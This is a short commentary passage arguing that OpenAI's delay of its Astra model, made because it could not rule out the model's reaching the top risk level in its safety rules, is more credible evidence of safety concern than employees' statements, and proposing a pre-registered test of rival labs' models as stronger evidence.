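A company's actions can be more convincing than its employees' statements to reporters. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the highest risk level in its safety rules. Anthropic said the same month that it wouldn't have to pause if it followed its planned safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious company. OpenAI lost time against its rivals by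 delaying, so the delay is better evidence of real concern than another general warning would have been.

The evidence would be even better if two rival labs ran the same test on their own models, recorded their results before seeing each other's, and both published a result that hurt their business.
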